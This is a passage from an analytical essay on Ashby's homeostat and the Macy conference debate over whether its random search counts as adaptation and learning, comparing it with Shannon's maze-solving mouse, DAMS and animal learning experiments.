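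Ashby's answer to Hutchinson was incomplete. The machine can't avoid trying bad settings, and its needles will stray while it does, but it need not oscillate once it has found a good one. In the two-unit example, a strength of −2 made the needles swing back and forth, but +0.5 gives real eigenvalues of about −0.29 and −1.71, so the needles return without oscillating.

None of this affects Ashby's definition of adaptation, which depends on the result, not the method. Hutchinson could have accepted that the homeostat adapts and still denied that it explains how ants adapt.

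### Pendulum, ball, thermostat, homeostat

A definition of adaptation that the homeostat satisfies is of little use if everything else satisfies it too. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who admires Ashby, writes in *The Self-Made Tapestry* (The Bactra Review) that Ashby's definition is "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that it uses the word in a private sense. He does not argue the point there, but some simple cases support it.

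If we push a pendulum, it swings back. Suppose we set a limit of 10° from the vertical on its angle. Small pushes will not take it outside that range, so its behaviour is adaptive by the definition, which requires only that the variable stay within limits. This would be true even without friction, when the pendulum would never come to rest. The obvious reply is that the angle is not an essential variable, because nothing happens to a pendulum at 11°.

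A ball in a bowl has a limit that nobody chose, which is the rim. If we push the ball over the rim, it does not come back. But it is still a ball, so it has not failed to survive in any ordinary sense.

A thermostat can keep the people in a house alive by holding the temperature within limits, but the thermostat itself would work equally well in a room at 5 °C. Ashby allows the chain of cause and effect to pass through the environment, as it does when a thirsty antelope walks to a river. He could therefore say that people who install a thermostat are behaving adaptively, but it would not follow that the thermostat itself behaves adaptively.

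If the pendulum doesn't adapt because its limits are not its own, then neither does the homeostat, since Ashby said that its optimum was arbitrary. If an observer may choose the limits, both adapt. Ashby had rejected the phrase "responds correctly" because it relied on the experimenter's opinion of what the animal ought to do, but his own definition, when applied to the homeostat, relies on the experimenter's opinion of where the needles ought to be.

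The word "lethal" is also a problem because, taken literally, it implies that the homeostat must die before it can adapt. In a passage of his later *Introduction to Cybernetics*, which the online post *Cf* reproduces, Ashby defines survival exactly. Let M₁ to Mₖ be the states in which a mouse is alive, and let C be some operation that threatens it. The mouse always survives C if C turns each of these states into a state that is also on the list. The homeostat does not meet this condition if the list contains only needle positions inside 45°. When the operator reverses a connection, a needle goes past 45°, and the machine could not adapt if it didn't, because the relay would not close.

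A journal entry Ashby wrote in January 1941 suggests a possible repair. He wrote that the cortex might be more sensitive than the rest of the body, so that a variable in the cortex would go out of its range first and set off a reorganisation. The 45° limit would then represent something like pain, such as a kitten feels when it singes its paw, and death would lie farther out. But the animal would survive only if none of the bad settings the machine tried before finding a stable one pushed it as far as death, and the principle of ultrastability doesn't guarantee this.

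Ultrastability gives Ashby a way to distinguish the homeostat from the other three. They recover from a disturbance as long as the rule that brings them back stays the same. A thermostat wired backwards, or the automatic pilot with its ailerons crossed, stays that way until someone repairs it, whereas the homeostat replaces a setting that has stopped working.

Alongside Ashby's passage about the cat, the Principia Cybernetica Web prints a definition of adaptation as "stability of success in the face of a changing environment", which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. The pendulum and the ball are stable, but they don't cope when the environment starts to work by a different rule.

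It also answers the suspicion that the fit between the machine and its limits is trivial. Shalizi's notebook page *Adaptation* (1997) opens with a joke by the physicist G. C. Lichtenberg about a man who marvels that cats have holes in their fur exactly where their eyes are. The fit between a bowl and a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of it is trivial in the same way. The homeostat's success is different because someone fixed the limits and the wirings separately, and many of the settings do not keep the needles within those limits.

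Ashby's own later work still poses a difficulty. In a 1962 paper, which Shalizi summarises in another notebook page, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby argued that no system really changes its own organisation. If the rule seems to change with the state of the system, we have overlooked part of the state, and there is a larger rule that never changes. On this view, the homeostat's uniselectors are simply four more variables, and all eight follow one fixed rule until they come to rest, like a ball in a very oddly shaped bowl. According to Complexity Digest's *[Classics] Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), an introduction to the 1962 paper, Ashby thought all the homeostat's adaptive novelty came from the random upper level that could reorganise the lower one, not from any innate tendency to change.

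Shalizi also points out that not every system settles. Some chaotic systems that conserve energy wander over nearly all their possible states. This contradicts Ashby's claim, in the later edition of *Design for a Brain*, that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one go towards equilibrium. So a designer has to provide even the oddly shaped bowl, as Ashby did by giving the machine friction and limits.

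If we look at all eight variables at once, the homeostat is only a ball in a bowl. If we draw a line between organism and environment, as Ashby did, then a change on one side leads to a compensating change on the other, which never happens between a ball and its bowl. In February 1943 he had noted that "adaptation" means two things, the adapted state and the process of finding it. A pendulum near the vertical is as much in an adapted state as the homeostat is. The stronger reason to call the homeostat adaptive is its process of finding that state, which consists of trying settings at random.

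## Does it matter that the machine searches at random?

Wiesner, Quastler and Bigelow all objected to the random trials, but for different reasons. Wiesner called the homeostat "randomly operated". Quastler thought that organisms had other ways of reaching a favourable condition. Bigelow saw no advantage in searching at random rather than systematically. His objection was about efficiency, so it would apply even if all animals searched at random.

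### "Randomly operated"

In an exchange quoted by Malapi-Nelson, Ashby interrupted Wiesner to say that he didn't like the term. He insisted that the machine's behaviour depends "determinately" on whether its essential variables are within their limits.

He was right about what starts and stops the search, since chance plays no part in whether a relay opens or closes. A randomly operated machine would change its settings whether or not they were stable. Suppose that one setting in a hundred is stable. The randomly operated machine would be in a stable setting about 1 per cent of the time, however long it ran. A machine that draws its settings in the same way but stops at the first stable one has a 63 per cent chance of finding one within 100 trials, and a 95 per cent chance within 300.

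Wiesner could still have pointed out that the trials were random, since Ashby had taken the uniselector values from a table of random numbers. Ashby's reply did not address this. "Randomly searching", a phrase Ashby himself was happy to use, is a fair description of the machine and a better one than "randomly operated".

### Other ways of finding a good condition

Quastler objected politely. As Malapi-Nelson quotes him, he assumed Ashby would agree that organisms have some way to reach a good state besides random search. Ashby answered, "I don't know of any other way an organism can do it."

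Taken literally, this is false, and Ashby's own book contains a counterexample. He attributes coughing to an inborn mechanism that develops under genetic control. An animal with something in its windpipe coughs without trying other things first. Ashby sets reflexes aside at the start of the book and deals only with learned behaviour, so he may have been thinking only of problems for which the animal has no reflex ready. He could also have said that natural selection found the cough by trial and error over many generations. That may well be true, but the animal that coughs is still not searching.

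The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings's experiment on *Stentor* is a doubtful example of random search, even though Ashby thought it the best introduction to ultrastability in living things. *Stentor* is a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube attached to a surface. Jennings released a cloud of carmine grains into the water currents that bring the animal its food. At first it carried on as normal, and then it bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it reversed the beating of its cilia, the fine hairs that drive the current, and threw the grains off. If that failed, it contracted into its tube, where it was safe but could not feed. Finally it broke loose and swam away to build a new tube elsewhere.

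Jennings reported that the animal usually bent aside before it reversed the current, and that contraction usually came after both. This order may not help predict which response will work, but it does reflect how much each one disrupts the animal. An animal that chose among the four responses at random would abandon its tube straight away one time in four, sometimes to escape a nuisance it could have avoided by bending. *Stentor* is a good example of trial and error, but its trials look more systematic than random.

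An organism could also use the size of an error to guide its next attempt. In the earlier example of two units, needle 1 ran away when the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 had a strength of 2, and its deviation doubled about every 1.7 units of time. At a strength of 1.5 it would double only every 3.1 units, and below 1 there is no runaway at all. The speed of the runaway therefore indicates how far the connection is from a stable value. A machine that measured it could keep adjusting the connection in whichever direction slowed the needle down. The homeostat ignores this information, because its relay registers only that the needle is out of limits. (With many units the speed would be a less reliable guide, since a change that helps with one set of connections can do harm with another.)

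Within about a year Ashby had moved some way towards Quastler's view. In *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1953) noted that the cortex "can do nothing better than search at random" if the environment is not constrained, but can profit if the environment offers constraint. A constraint here is a regularity that makes some combinations of events more likely than others or rules them out. Few animals live in a world without regularities they could exploit, so this was a large concession.

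### Random search against systematic search

We know of Bigelow's complaint from Ashby's journal. A small calculation shows how far Bigelow was right.

Let M be the number of settings and K the number that are stable. Suppose first that the machine draws each setting independently, so it may draw the same one twice. Each trial then succeeds with probability K/M, and the machine needs M/K trials on average to find a stable setting. The average follows from a result that Ashby proves in the appendix to his book.

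Now suppose that the machine tries the settings in a random order without repeating any. The K stable settings divide the M − K unstable ones into K + 1 stretches, with an average length of (M − K)/(K + 1). The machine has to try every setting in the first stretch and then one more, which is stable, so it needs an average of (M + 1)/(K + 1) trials.

The homeostat has 390,625 settings. If 3,906 of them (about 1 per cent) are stable, independent random draws and working through a list both take about 100 trials on average to find one. If only one setting is stable, random draws take 390,625 trials on average and the list takes 195,313. At three seconds a trial, that is nearly fourteen days for random draws and nearly seven for the list. Bigelow was right that random search is never quicker on average, but it always takes less than twice as long, and the difference almost disappears when stable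 settings are fairly common.

Random search protects against an unlucky ordering of the settings. Suppose the machine instead worked through a fixed list, with the 3,906 stable settings all at the end. It would need 386,720 trials every time it started from the top, while independent random draws would still need about 100. A designer who doesn't know where the stable settings are can get similar protection by shuffling the list, which makes such an order extremely unlikely. Ashby may have had something like this in mind in 1954, when he indexed a page of his journal with the remark that random searching "is more general". The remark appears in ashby.info's *Searching*, part of the online index to the journal. Malapi-Nelson quotes no such answer to Bigelow from the session itself.

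The actual homeostat matches neither of the two searches being compared. Only the uniselectors of units outside their limits step, so the machine does not draw whole settings independently. Each uniselector also goes through the same 25 positions in the same order. A single unit acting on itself therefore searches the way Bigelow preferred, through a shuffled list without repeats. If 12 of its 25 positions are stable, it needs 2 trials on average, against about 2.1 for independent draws.

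With several units, the fixed order could keep the machine from trying most of its settings. If all four uniselectors always stepped together, they would return to their starting positions after 25 steps and would have tried only 25 of the 390,625 settings. The needles are unlikely to cross their limits together every time, but nothing in the design ensures that the machine will eventually try every setting. The distinction that Ashby and Bigelow were arguing about was not clear-cut in the machine itself.

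### Why blind search fails with many parts

Ashby had published a much stronger objection. In *Design for a Brain* he imagines an animal that must find one setting that suits several environments, where any given setting has a one in ten chance of suiting each. The animal tries ten settings a second, much faster than the homeostat, which tries one every two or three seconds. It needs a second on average to find a setting that suits one environment, and about a minute and a half for three. For twenty it needs 3.2 billion centuries, which Ashby calls equivalent to "never".

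He then asks how long a system of a thousand variables would take to become stable if each had an even chance of doing so in any given second. The answer depends on how the successes may come about. Here N is the number of variables and p the chance for each one:

| How the variables become stable | Average time | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | (1/p)ᴺ seconds | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
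| One after another | N/p seconds | about 33 minutes |
| Each on its own, side by side | of the order of 1/p seconds | a few seconds |

Ashby prints 8 minutes and half a second for the last two cases, apparently because he multiplied by p where his formulas divide by it. Even "a few seconds" is slightly too short for the third, because a typical variable needs two seconds but the slowest of a thousand will need about eleven. These errors don't affect his point, which is that the first case takes vastly longer than the other two.

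A systematic search would still be impractical in the first case. If exactly one combination worked, going through a list without repeats would halve the time, but half of 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries is still far too long. The search takes this long because everything has to be right in a single trial, whatever the order of the trials.

Ashby also tried to find out how rare stable settings are. With two variables and strengths drawn evenly from either side of zero, the chance of stability is a quarter. Stability requires the variables' effects on themselves to add up to less than zero and the determinant of the matrix to be positive, and each condition is met half the time. If both variables always pull themselves back towards the centre, the chance rises to three quarters.

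Ashby found no formula for larger systems, so he experimented. He filled matrices with whole numbers between −9 and +9 from a table of random numbers and tested each matrix with a rule that decides whether a system is stable without finding its eigenvalues. The labour grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables. He admitted that the results "prove little", but he thought they suggested that a large system assembled at random is rarely stable. He recommended assuming that such a system is unstable unless someone can show otherwise.

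These were linear systems with one simple distribution of strengths, and nobody supposes a brain is like that. Stability is also much more likely if each variable has a strong enough tendency to correct itself. But Ashby's argument did not depend on the exact odds. A homeostat with as many units as the brain has nerve cells, which he put at ten billion, would have practically no chance of finding a stable setting. He wrote that "we would wait for ever" if people worked like homeostats and waited for one setting to give them their whole adult adaptation.

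### Keeping a partial success

In all three rows of the table, each variable succeeds by pure chance. In the last two rows, unlike the first, the system can keep one success while it searches for the next.

Ashby compares this to a crystal growing in a solution. The smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, and if they all had to fall into place at the same instant, no crystal would form. But a molecule that happens to arrive in the right position can attach to a crystal that has already started, whatever the other molecules are doing.

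To search in this way, a machine must detect that one part has succeeded and then leave that part alone. The homeostat's separate relays can partly detect a success, but its units disturb one another too much to preserve it.

Some animals seem to have parts that adapt separately. Ashby cites an experiment in which the zoologist G. Parker fed a sea anemone from one side of its mouth, alternating bits of meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the anemone took the meat and rejected the paper. When Parker moved to the other side of the mouth, the anemone accepted both again, until that side also began to reject the paper. Adaptation on one side neither disturbed nor helped adaptation on the other. Because such parts don't affect one another, an animal made entirely of them could hardly coordinate its legs.

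Ashby wanted something between the two extremes, which he called a multistable system. It would consist of many ultrastable systems joined together, with variables that are active only some of the time. Such a system would suit the temporarily separable environments he had described at the conference. He also argued that it would adapt part by part if it could, because when a change can happen by a fast process or a slow one, the fast process uses up the material before the slow one gets going. In one of his chemical examples, a reaction would need thirteen molecules to collide at once if it happened in a single step. Instead, it goes through a series of simpler steps, the slowest of which needs only three.

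He demonstrated a small version with three units of the homeostat. He put bars across the troughs of units 2 and 3 so that their needles could swing only one way. Unit 1 then interacted with unit 2 when its needle was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The initial connections were unstable. The uniselector's first move made unit 1 stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3, and its second did the reverse. The third brought no improvement, and the fourth made unit 1 stable with both.

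Ashby presents this as a success, and for three units it was. But the tracing also shows that when unit 1 searched for a setting that worked with unit 3, it lost the one that worked with unit 2. If it had needed to suit twenty units in this way, its odds would have been the same as those of the animal with twenty environments.

### The second machine

Ashby had been thinking about a more advanced machine since he built the homeostat, and by the time of the conference he had begun to build one. He called it DAMS, for Dispersive and Multistable System. "Dispersive" meant that different stimuli would activate different parts of it. As Malapi-Nelson explains, Ashby fitted it with neon tubes, which conduct electricity only when the voltage passes a threshold. Unlike the homeostat's wires, which always conduct, an unlit tube can cut one part off from another, so a part that had found a stable state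 could keep it while the others continued to search.

Ashby first tried to plan the connections, but found the possibilities too complicated to trace from design to performance. Then it occurred to him that his own theory made the planning irrelevant, so he decided to "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust". He likewise wrote in the preface to *Design for a Brain* that a system that adapts must be "assembled largely at random", and that such a machine would not be wholly chaotic, though one might expect it to be.

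DAMS did not bear this out. Ashby found it "exceedingly difficult to understand" when it had only ten valves (vacuum tubes), and it eventually had a hundred. Malapi-Nelson writes that Ashby watched it for two years and that it behaved chaotically and never became stable by itself. This may be too strong, because ashby.info's *Other Index 4*, which collects Ashby's index cards on the machine, has entries on its resting states, on its habituation (a response that dwindles as a stimulus is repeated) and on a "higher order stability" in the number of neon tubes lit. DAMS apparently settled in some respects but did not adapt in the way Ashby was looking for.

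One of the cards reads, "DAMS is too small to show multistability". It refers to a journal page that comes before Ashby's notes on the Macy conference, so he went to New York knowing that the new machine had not yet overcome the limits of the old one. He neglected DAMS from March 1953 until August 1956, and a later card has the comment that it "was built by an ignoramus".

One likely reason for the failure is that random wiring does not tend to separate the parts in useful places. A neon tube may cut off a part that still needs correcting, or open a path to one that has already settled. Ashby (1956), in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, recorded a proof that separation between the learning parts was necessary, and thought it better than the argument in his book. He still had to explain where the separation came from. In the book's 1960 edition, which Malapi-Nelson quotes, he concluded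 that a complex system needs extra controls, which only a process of selection can supply, and that in living things this process is natural selection. His notes for a second version of the machine, listed in ashby.info's *DAMS Mark II (Dispersive and Multistable System)*, include the resolution that "My artificial brain must concentrate on selection".

The failure of one machine, which its builder thought too small, is weak evidence against random wiring in general, but it does count against the confident claims in the preface. It also supports Quastler's case, because an animal that inherits a useful division into parts need not rely on random search alone.

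In 1961 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge described a related difficulty in *Learning in Random Nets*. An obvious way to improve a network is to make small changes and keep those that raise its performance, as a walker in fog might find a hilltop by always stepping uphill. But they pointed out that in many hard problems, most small changes make no difference and a few make a very large one. They called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills with steep sides. A walker on flat ground has no slope to follow, and taking more steps of the same size doesn't show which way to go.

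The homeostat's relay closes whether a needle runs away slowly or fast, so it doesn't distinguish a nearly good setting from a hopeless one. Dividing the system into parts helps because it replaces one unlikely success with many likelier ones. Measuring how badly a setting fails would also help, if the measurement reliably showed how close the setting was to a good one. Neither change requires the trials to be less random.

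### Blind trials and intelligence

Bigelow's 1943 paper had paired random behaviour with purposeless behaviour, so "random" was probably not a neutral word to him. But a random trial shows only that the searcher has no information about where the answer lies, or doesn't use it, and an intelligent searcher can be in that position. Some time before the conference, Ashby wrote admiringly in his journal that the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal and the Spanish school had developed their stains for nerve tissue almost entirely by trial, error and small improvements, "without the slightest rational foundation".

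Nobody would call Cajal unintelligent for trying stains blindly. When he saw under the microscope that one stain was slightly better than the last, he could vary that one next. The homeostat's trials are just as blind, but it can't detect slight improvements, so it can't build on them.

The trial counts can also help us tell whether a search is blind. If one setting in a hundred is good, a blind search will need about a hundred trials. An animal that faces the same odds and regularly needs only ten must be using some information, however haphazard its movements look. Hutchinson and Ashby could have tested their disagreement about the ant by comparing the time it took to find the sugar with the time aimless wandering would have taken. Neither gives a figure in the passages that Malapi-Nelson quotes.

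## Does finding a solution count as learning?

Bigelow granted that the homeostat finds a solution but doubted that it learned anything by doing so. The argument on pages 103 to 106 of the transcript was mostly about that doubt. The speakers' words below are as Malapi-Nelson quotes them.

### From the maze to the mouse

When Bigelow first asked how the machine's finding an equilibrium was comparable to learning, Ashby told him that his opinion was as good as Ashby's own. Ashby seems to have taken this as a question about the word "learning". Bigelow then asked what the machine does that is like the behaviour we call learning when an animal is in a maze. After a gap in the quotation, Wiesner remarks that Shannon came close to having a learning machine. "That is the point," said Bigelow. He said Ashby could call the homeostat's success anything he wanted, but wondered "why finding a solution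 necessarily implies that it learns anything".

Ashby answered that if we leave introspection out, we base the word "learning" on observations of "this sort of thing happening". Young then objected that the homeostat showed no change of state, whereas a system that has learned has "different properties than those it had before". Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow said yes, and Ashby replied that "the homeostat behaves differently" too.

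Ashby's reply doesn't prove that the homeostat learns. Bigelow had agreed that whatever learns behaves differently afterwards, but Ashby needed the converse, that whatever behaves differently has learned. That is false, because a rat with a sprained leg behaves differently without having learned anything.

This was a better answer to Young, because the uniselectors do change position during a search and stay in the new position when it ends. In Ashby's run with two units, a push on needle 2 moved needle 1 in one direction before the search and in the other direction after it. If Young required only that the machine have different properties after the search, the homeostat met his requirement.

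On the next page Bigelow illustrated his objection with a box that has a hole in the bottom and a ball bearing inside. If you keep banging at the box, he said, the ball will eventually fall through, and that would be "in your sense, a way of learning". Pitts replied that the homeostat was "a bit better than that".

On page 105 Bigelow asked whether the homeostat was a learning device as it stood, and Pitts said that it was. McCulloch asked whether Shannon's mechanical mouse was one, and Bigelow answered, "Surely." McCulloch concluded that the homeostat was a learning device too, "in just that sense Shannon's mouse learns how to run one maze". The quotations end a page later with Bateson's question to Hutchinson about ecological systems.

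### Three things that "learning" can mean

The speakers were applying different tests, which we can separate as follows:

- **Change:** the system behaves differently afterwards.
- **Retention:** the effect of a past trial lasts and makes the system better at the same problem next time.
- **Accumulation:** the system keeps its old solutions while it learns new ones.

Ashby appealed to change in his reply to Young. Bigelow's question about the maze makes most sense as a demand for retention. An animal might find the food every time, but nobody would say it had learned the maze if it entered as many blind alleys on its twentieth run as on its first. McCulloch implicitly left out accumulation when he said "one maze". Young's test lies somewhere between change and retention, because he asked for new properties but did not require them to be useful.

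Ashby's appeal to the objective meaning of "learning" supports Bigelow's position more than his own. Psychologists who study rats cannot ask them to introspect either. They run the same rat through the same maze repeatedly and say it is learning if it makes fewer wrong turns. A single successful run cannot show whether the number of wrong turns is falling.

### The ball bearing

Bigelow's box resembles the homeostat in several ways. The blows move the ball without guiding it towards the hole, and the process stops once the ball is in the hole, where further blows can't dislodge it. The box also behaves differently afterwards, since it no longer rattles, so it would count as having learned if a change in behaviour were enough.

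The box fails the test of retention. If each blow has a one in fifty chance of sending the ball through the hole, the ball will take fifty blows on average to fall out. If we put it back, it will take another fifty on average, because the first success left the box unchanged.

The homeostat does better. In the earlier example with two units, a small nudge set off a search that ended in a stable setting, so a second nudge of the same size would die away without a single step. This would have been a good reason for Pitts's remark, though Malapi-Nelson quotes none.

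Bigelow could have answered by comparing the homeostat to a combination lock. If the owner finds the combination by luck and leaves the dials where they are, the lock will open at once the next morning. The homeostat keeps its solution in the same way, by leaving its uniselectors where they stopped. It has no separate record from which it could restore their positions if someone moved them.

Ashby would probably have replied that a memory need not be a separate record. In *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1951), which runs into 1952, he worked out a definition of memory before he left for the conference and returned to the subject afterward. In one of the later summaries, he equates memory with "change of resting state" and adds that a system must have more than one such state to have a memory. A pendulum has only one, because it ends up hanging straight down however it is pushed, so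 once it is at rest its history can't affect what it does next. The homeostat can come to rest with its uniselectors in many different positions, and those positions affect how it responds to the next push.

Ashby's definition gives Young's "change of state" an exact meaning, and by it the homeostat literally has a memory. But the ball bearing also has more than one resting state, one inside the box and one on the floor, so by the same definition the box has a memory too. The definition requires a change to last, but it doesn't require the improvement that Bigelow was asking about.

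### Shannon's mouse

Everyone in the quoted exchange used Shannon's maze machine as a standard of comparison, so it matters what the machine could do. According to Sugimoto (2010), in *クロード・シャノンの迷路探索機* ("Claude Shannon's maze-solving machines"), Shannon first built a version in which a metal "finger" moved through the maze, and then the better-known one with a mouse. His only published paper on the subject is the record of his 1951 talk to the Macy group. It describes the finger version, so the members encountered that one first.

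A contemporary account, which the website Cyberneticzoo reprints in *1952 – "Theseus" Maze-Solving Mouse*, describes the mouse as a two-inch bar magnet with three wheels and copper whiskers. Its "brain" was a set of switching relays like those in a dial telephone system, and its goal was an electric terminal that rang a bell when the whiskers touched it. The mouse could solve "more than a million million" different mazes. The number probably comes from the walls. A maze of five squares by five has forty places for an inner wall, and if each may be open or closed, there are 2⁴⁰ arrangements, or about 1.1 million million. (Some of them would wall off the goal.)

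The machine's memory was a set of relays that recorded the direction in which the mouse, or the finger, had last left each square. There are four directions, so two relays per square are enough, or fifty for the whole maze. On its first run the machine tried one direction after another, ran into walls and backed out of dead ends. Each time it left a square, the new direction replaced the old one.

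The machine needs only the last direction in which the mouse left each square. Suppose that the mouse last left square A on its tenth move and entered square B. Unless B is the goal, the mouse must have left B on a later move, so B's recorded direction is more recent than A's. The same is true of each square that follows. Because the moves keep getting later, the path can't loop back on itself, and it can end only at the goal. If placed in any square it has visited, the mouse will therefore go to the goal without a wrong turn, though not always by the shortest route.

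The mouse thus easily passes the test of retention but fails the test of accumulation. If moving a wall blocks a recorded direction, the mouse has to search again, and the directions it finds replace the old ones. Each square has room for only one direction, so the memory can't hold two mazes that require different turns in the same square. The contemporary account presents this as an advantage, with the mouse learning each new maze and then "instantly forgetting it" to be ready for the next.

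McCulloch's comparison with the mouse was therefore well chosen. When Bigelow said that the mouse was "surely" a learning device, he accepted that a device can learn by keeping its current solution, even if it loses earlier ones. After that, he could not deny that the homeostat learns on the grounds that it loses old solutions. He could only argue that it fails to keep its current solution, but the homeostat does keep it.

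Nobody had to rewire either machine for a new task. Each replaced its old solution by itself, and its weakness was that it could not keep both the old solution and the new. Malapi-Nelson is therefore not quite right to take the word "one" to mean that each machine could solve a single task and then had to be rewired for the next.

The two memories still differ in size and, more importantly, in whether one part can change without affecting the rest. The mouse's fifty relays hold fifty yes-or-no choices, while the homeostat's 390,625 settings are equivalent to fewer than nineteen. The mouse stores a separate direction for each square. If a wall moves in one corner of the maze, it may have to relearn a few squares, but it keeps the directions for squares it doesn't re-enter. In the homeostat, one step of a unit's uniselector changes every connection into the unit that the uniselector controls,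 and through them the behaviour of the other units.

After the conference, Ashby visited Pitts and Wiener in Cambridge and then Shannon at Bell Laboratories, according to his list of stops on the American trip (Ashby 1952). His notes on the following pages cover "Shannon's mechanical brains", another maze-solving machine that he connects with Richard Wallace of Philadelphia, and the amount of information in the homeostat. He may have planned the visit to Shannon long before Bigelow asked about mazes, but he evidently thought the comparison worth looking into.

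### Returning to an old problem

Nudging the machine a second time in an unchanged environment is an easier test than changing the environment, letting the machine adapt, and then restoring the original environment.

In a simplified example, one unit acts only on itself, and its uniselector has six positions instead of 25. The strength of this self-action is negative at positions 1, 2 and 5 and positive at positions 3, 4 and 6. The unit is stable when the strength is negative, so it can come to rest at positions 1, 2 and 5. If the operator reverses the polarity by hand, the signs flip and the stable positions become 3, 4 and 6.

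When the operator reverses the polarity, a unit at rest in position 2 moves to position 3 and stops there. When the operator restores the original polarity, position 3 becomes unstable. The unit can't step backwards, so it goes on through 4 to 5. It has solved the original problem again, but it had to search again and found a different solution. A unit that started in position 1 also goes to 3 and then ends up in 5, so after the two changes nobody could tell from the uniselectors which unit had started where.

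In this example, the trace of the starting position disappears when the environment first changes. Ashby noted in the same volume of his journal that returning a condition to its earlier value can cause a further loss of information. So restoring an old environment does not necessarily restore the old adaptation, and may destroy some of what remains of it.

The homeostat also doesn't improve with practice. With the real 25 positions, about half of them positive and half negative, the unit takes about two steps on average after each reversal. It takes as many after the hundredth reversal as after the first, because nothing in the machine makes later searches shorter. Rats that have to reverse the same turn repeatedly usually get quicker at it. The homeostat has no means of doing what Bateson called learning to learn.

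The four cases compare as follows:

| | Change | Retention | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearing in a box | Yes, the rattling stops | No, a ball put back takes as long to fall out | No |
| Homeostat | Yes | Yes, until the environment changes | No, unless one setting happens to suit both environments |
| Shannon's mouse | Yes | Yes, until the maze changes | Only in squares that the new search leaves alone |
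| Rat in a maze | Yes | Yes | To a large extent |

The rat's advantage in the last column is a matter of degree, because new learning interferes with old learning in living things too, an effect psychologists call retroactive inhibition. A definition of learning that required perfect accumulation would therefore exclude human beings. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby cites an experiment by G. E. Müller and A. Pilzecker in which people learned a lesson and took a test on it half an hour later. Those who had been idle in the meantime recalled 56 per cent, while those who had spent the half-hour learning something else recalled only 26 per cent.

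### Training by punishment

Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, published the same year, gives Bigelow a better answer than "the homeostat behaves differently". It describes how a trainer can teach the homeostat a response by punishing it.

He used three units. The trainer wanted needle 2 to move up whenever he pushed needle 1 down. If needle 2 moved down instead, he punished the machine by driving needle 3 past its limit. Unit 3's relay then closed and its uniselector stepped, which changed how the three units acted on one another. The trainer pushed needle 1 again and repeated the punishment only if the response was still wrong. Eventually, pushing needle 1 down moved needle 2 up.

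Each punishment changed the machine's setting at random, without any information about how to improve it, and the trainer decided whether to keep the new setting. If half of the settings produced the right response, a machine that started with a wrong one would need two punishments on average.

Ashby points out that the trainer need not be a person. He describes a pike that was separated from some minnows by a sheet of glass and struck its nose whenever it dashed at them. Hitting the glass punished every dash as reliably as a trainer could have. The consequence must depend on the response, so that a loop runs from the animal through the world and back.

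The same requirement excludes one well-known kind of learning. Ashby compares Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs with an experiment by the psychologist G. C. Grindley, in which a guinea pig got a piece of carrot only if it turned its head to the right when a buzzer sounded. Pavlov's dogs got their food after the signal whatever they did, so there was no loop. A machine that changes its wiring only when its behaviour has bad results is a plausible model of the guinea pig but a much poorer model of the dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal although nothing went wrong when they didn't.

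Training by punishment meets the test of retention. The trainer sets the same problem several times, and the machine gets it wrong at first and right later. This form of the test should have appealed to Bigelow, and anyone can check the result by watching the needles. But Ashby doesn't mention the experiment in the passages that Malapi-Nelson quotes.

The homeostat does not meet the test of accumulation. In his demonstration, Ashby taught the machine one response. If he had gone on to teach the same units another, each punishment would have moved a uniselector on which the first response depended, and might have erased that response.

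Ashby returned to training in 1956, when he divided the environments to which a system must adapt into those that contain a teacher and those that don't. He indexed his abstract description of a teacher under essential variables as "sequenced by teacher". The phrase suggests that a teacher helps partly by setting problems in a good order. That would fit his earlier point that a system saves a lot of time by adapting to one thing at a time.

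### Habituation

A snail draws in its horns when someone taps the surface it is crawling on. If the taps continue and do no harm, it gradually stops responding. This is habituation, one of the simplest things people call learning, and *Design for a Brain* explains how an ultrastable system could habituate.

Suppose someone gives needle 1 the same knock once a minute. With some settings, the knock sends needle 2 past 45°, so unit 2's relay closes and its uniselector steps to a new setting. With others, needle 2 moves only 20° and the uniselector doesn't move. Because large responses tend to change the setting and small ones don't, after enough knocks we should expect to find the machine in a setting that gives a small response, although nobody designed it to ignore knocks.

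This elegant explanation doesn't fit the snail exactly. The machine's response changes in jumps, and once the largest movement is below 45°, further knocks of the same strength don't change the response. A setting that gives a response of 40° is as likely to last as one that gives 5°. To produce a gradual decline like the snail's, the knocks would have to vary in strength, so that an occasional strong one dislodged a setting like the 40° one.

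Ashby wrote in his journal after the conference that "Habituation implies memory". This must be right, at least in his sense of "memory", because the tenth knock can have a different effect from the first only if something in the system has changed in between. Whether habituation also meets the test of retention depends on whether a smaller response is a better one. It is better for a snail under harmless taps, since the snail can't look for food with its horns drawn in. To judge whether it is better for the homeostat, we would have to say what problem the knocks pose.

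Bigelow's box rattles when someone bangs it, but stops after enough bangs. A listener who couldn't see the ball inside would have a good record of habituation.

By 1957 Ashby had become more cautious about habituation. He noted that a system may show "anti-habituation", and one of his index entries reads "Habituation is not necessary". Whether repeated stimulation weakens a response therefore depends on how the system is built.

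### Accumulating adaptations

The homeostat's greatest weakness as a model of learning was that it could not accumulate solutions. Ashby worked on this problem for years. In 1952 he wrote in his journal that a multistable system, his larger system made of many ultrastable ones, had the problem of getting "its forgetting right". It has to abandon connections that don't work, as the homeostat does, while keeping the ones that do.

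Four years later he found that a system that tries to correct many responses without discrimination reaches a kind of stalemate. It settles at a certain fraction of correct responses, and if it happens to do better for a while, it drifts back. The more responses are already right, the more likely it is that correcting a wrong one will upset some of the right ones.

A small example shows how this works. (The numbers are illustrative and not Ashby's.) Suppose a system needs a hundred correct responses. Each trial aims at one wrong response and has an even chance of putting it right. But each trial also has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling any given response that is already right. If m responses are right, a trial gains half a response on average and loses 0.02m. The two are equal when

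0.02m = 0.5

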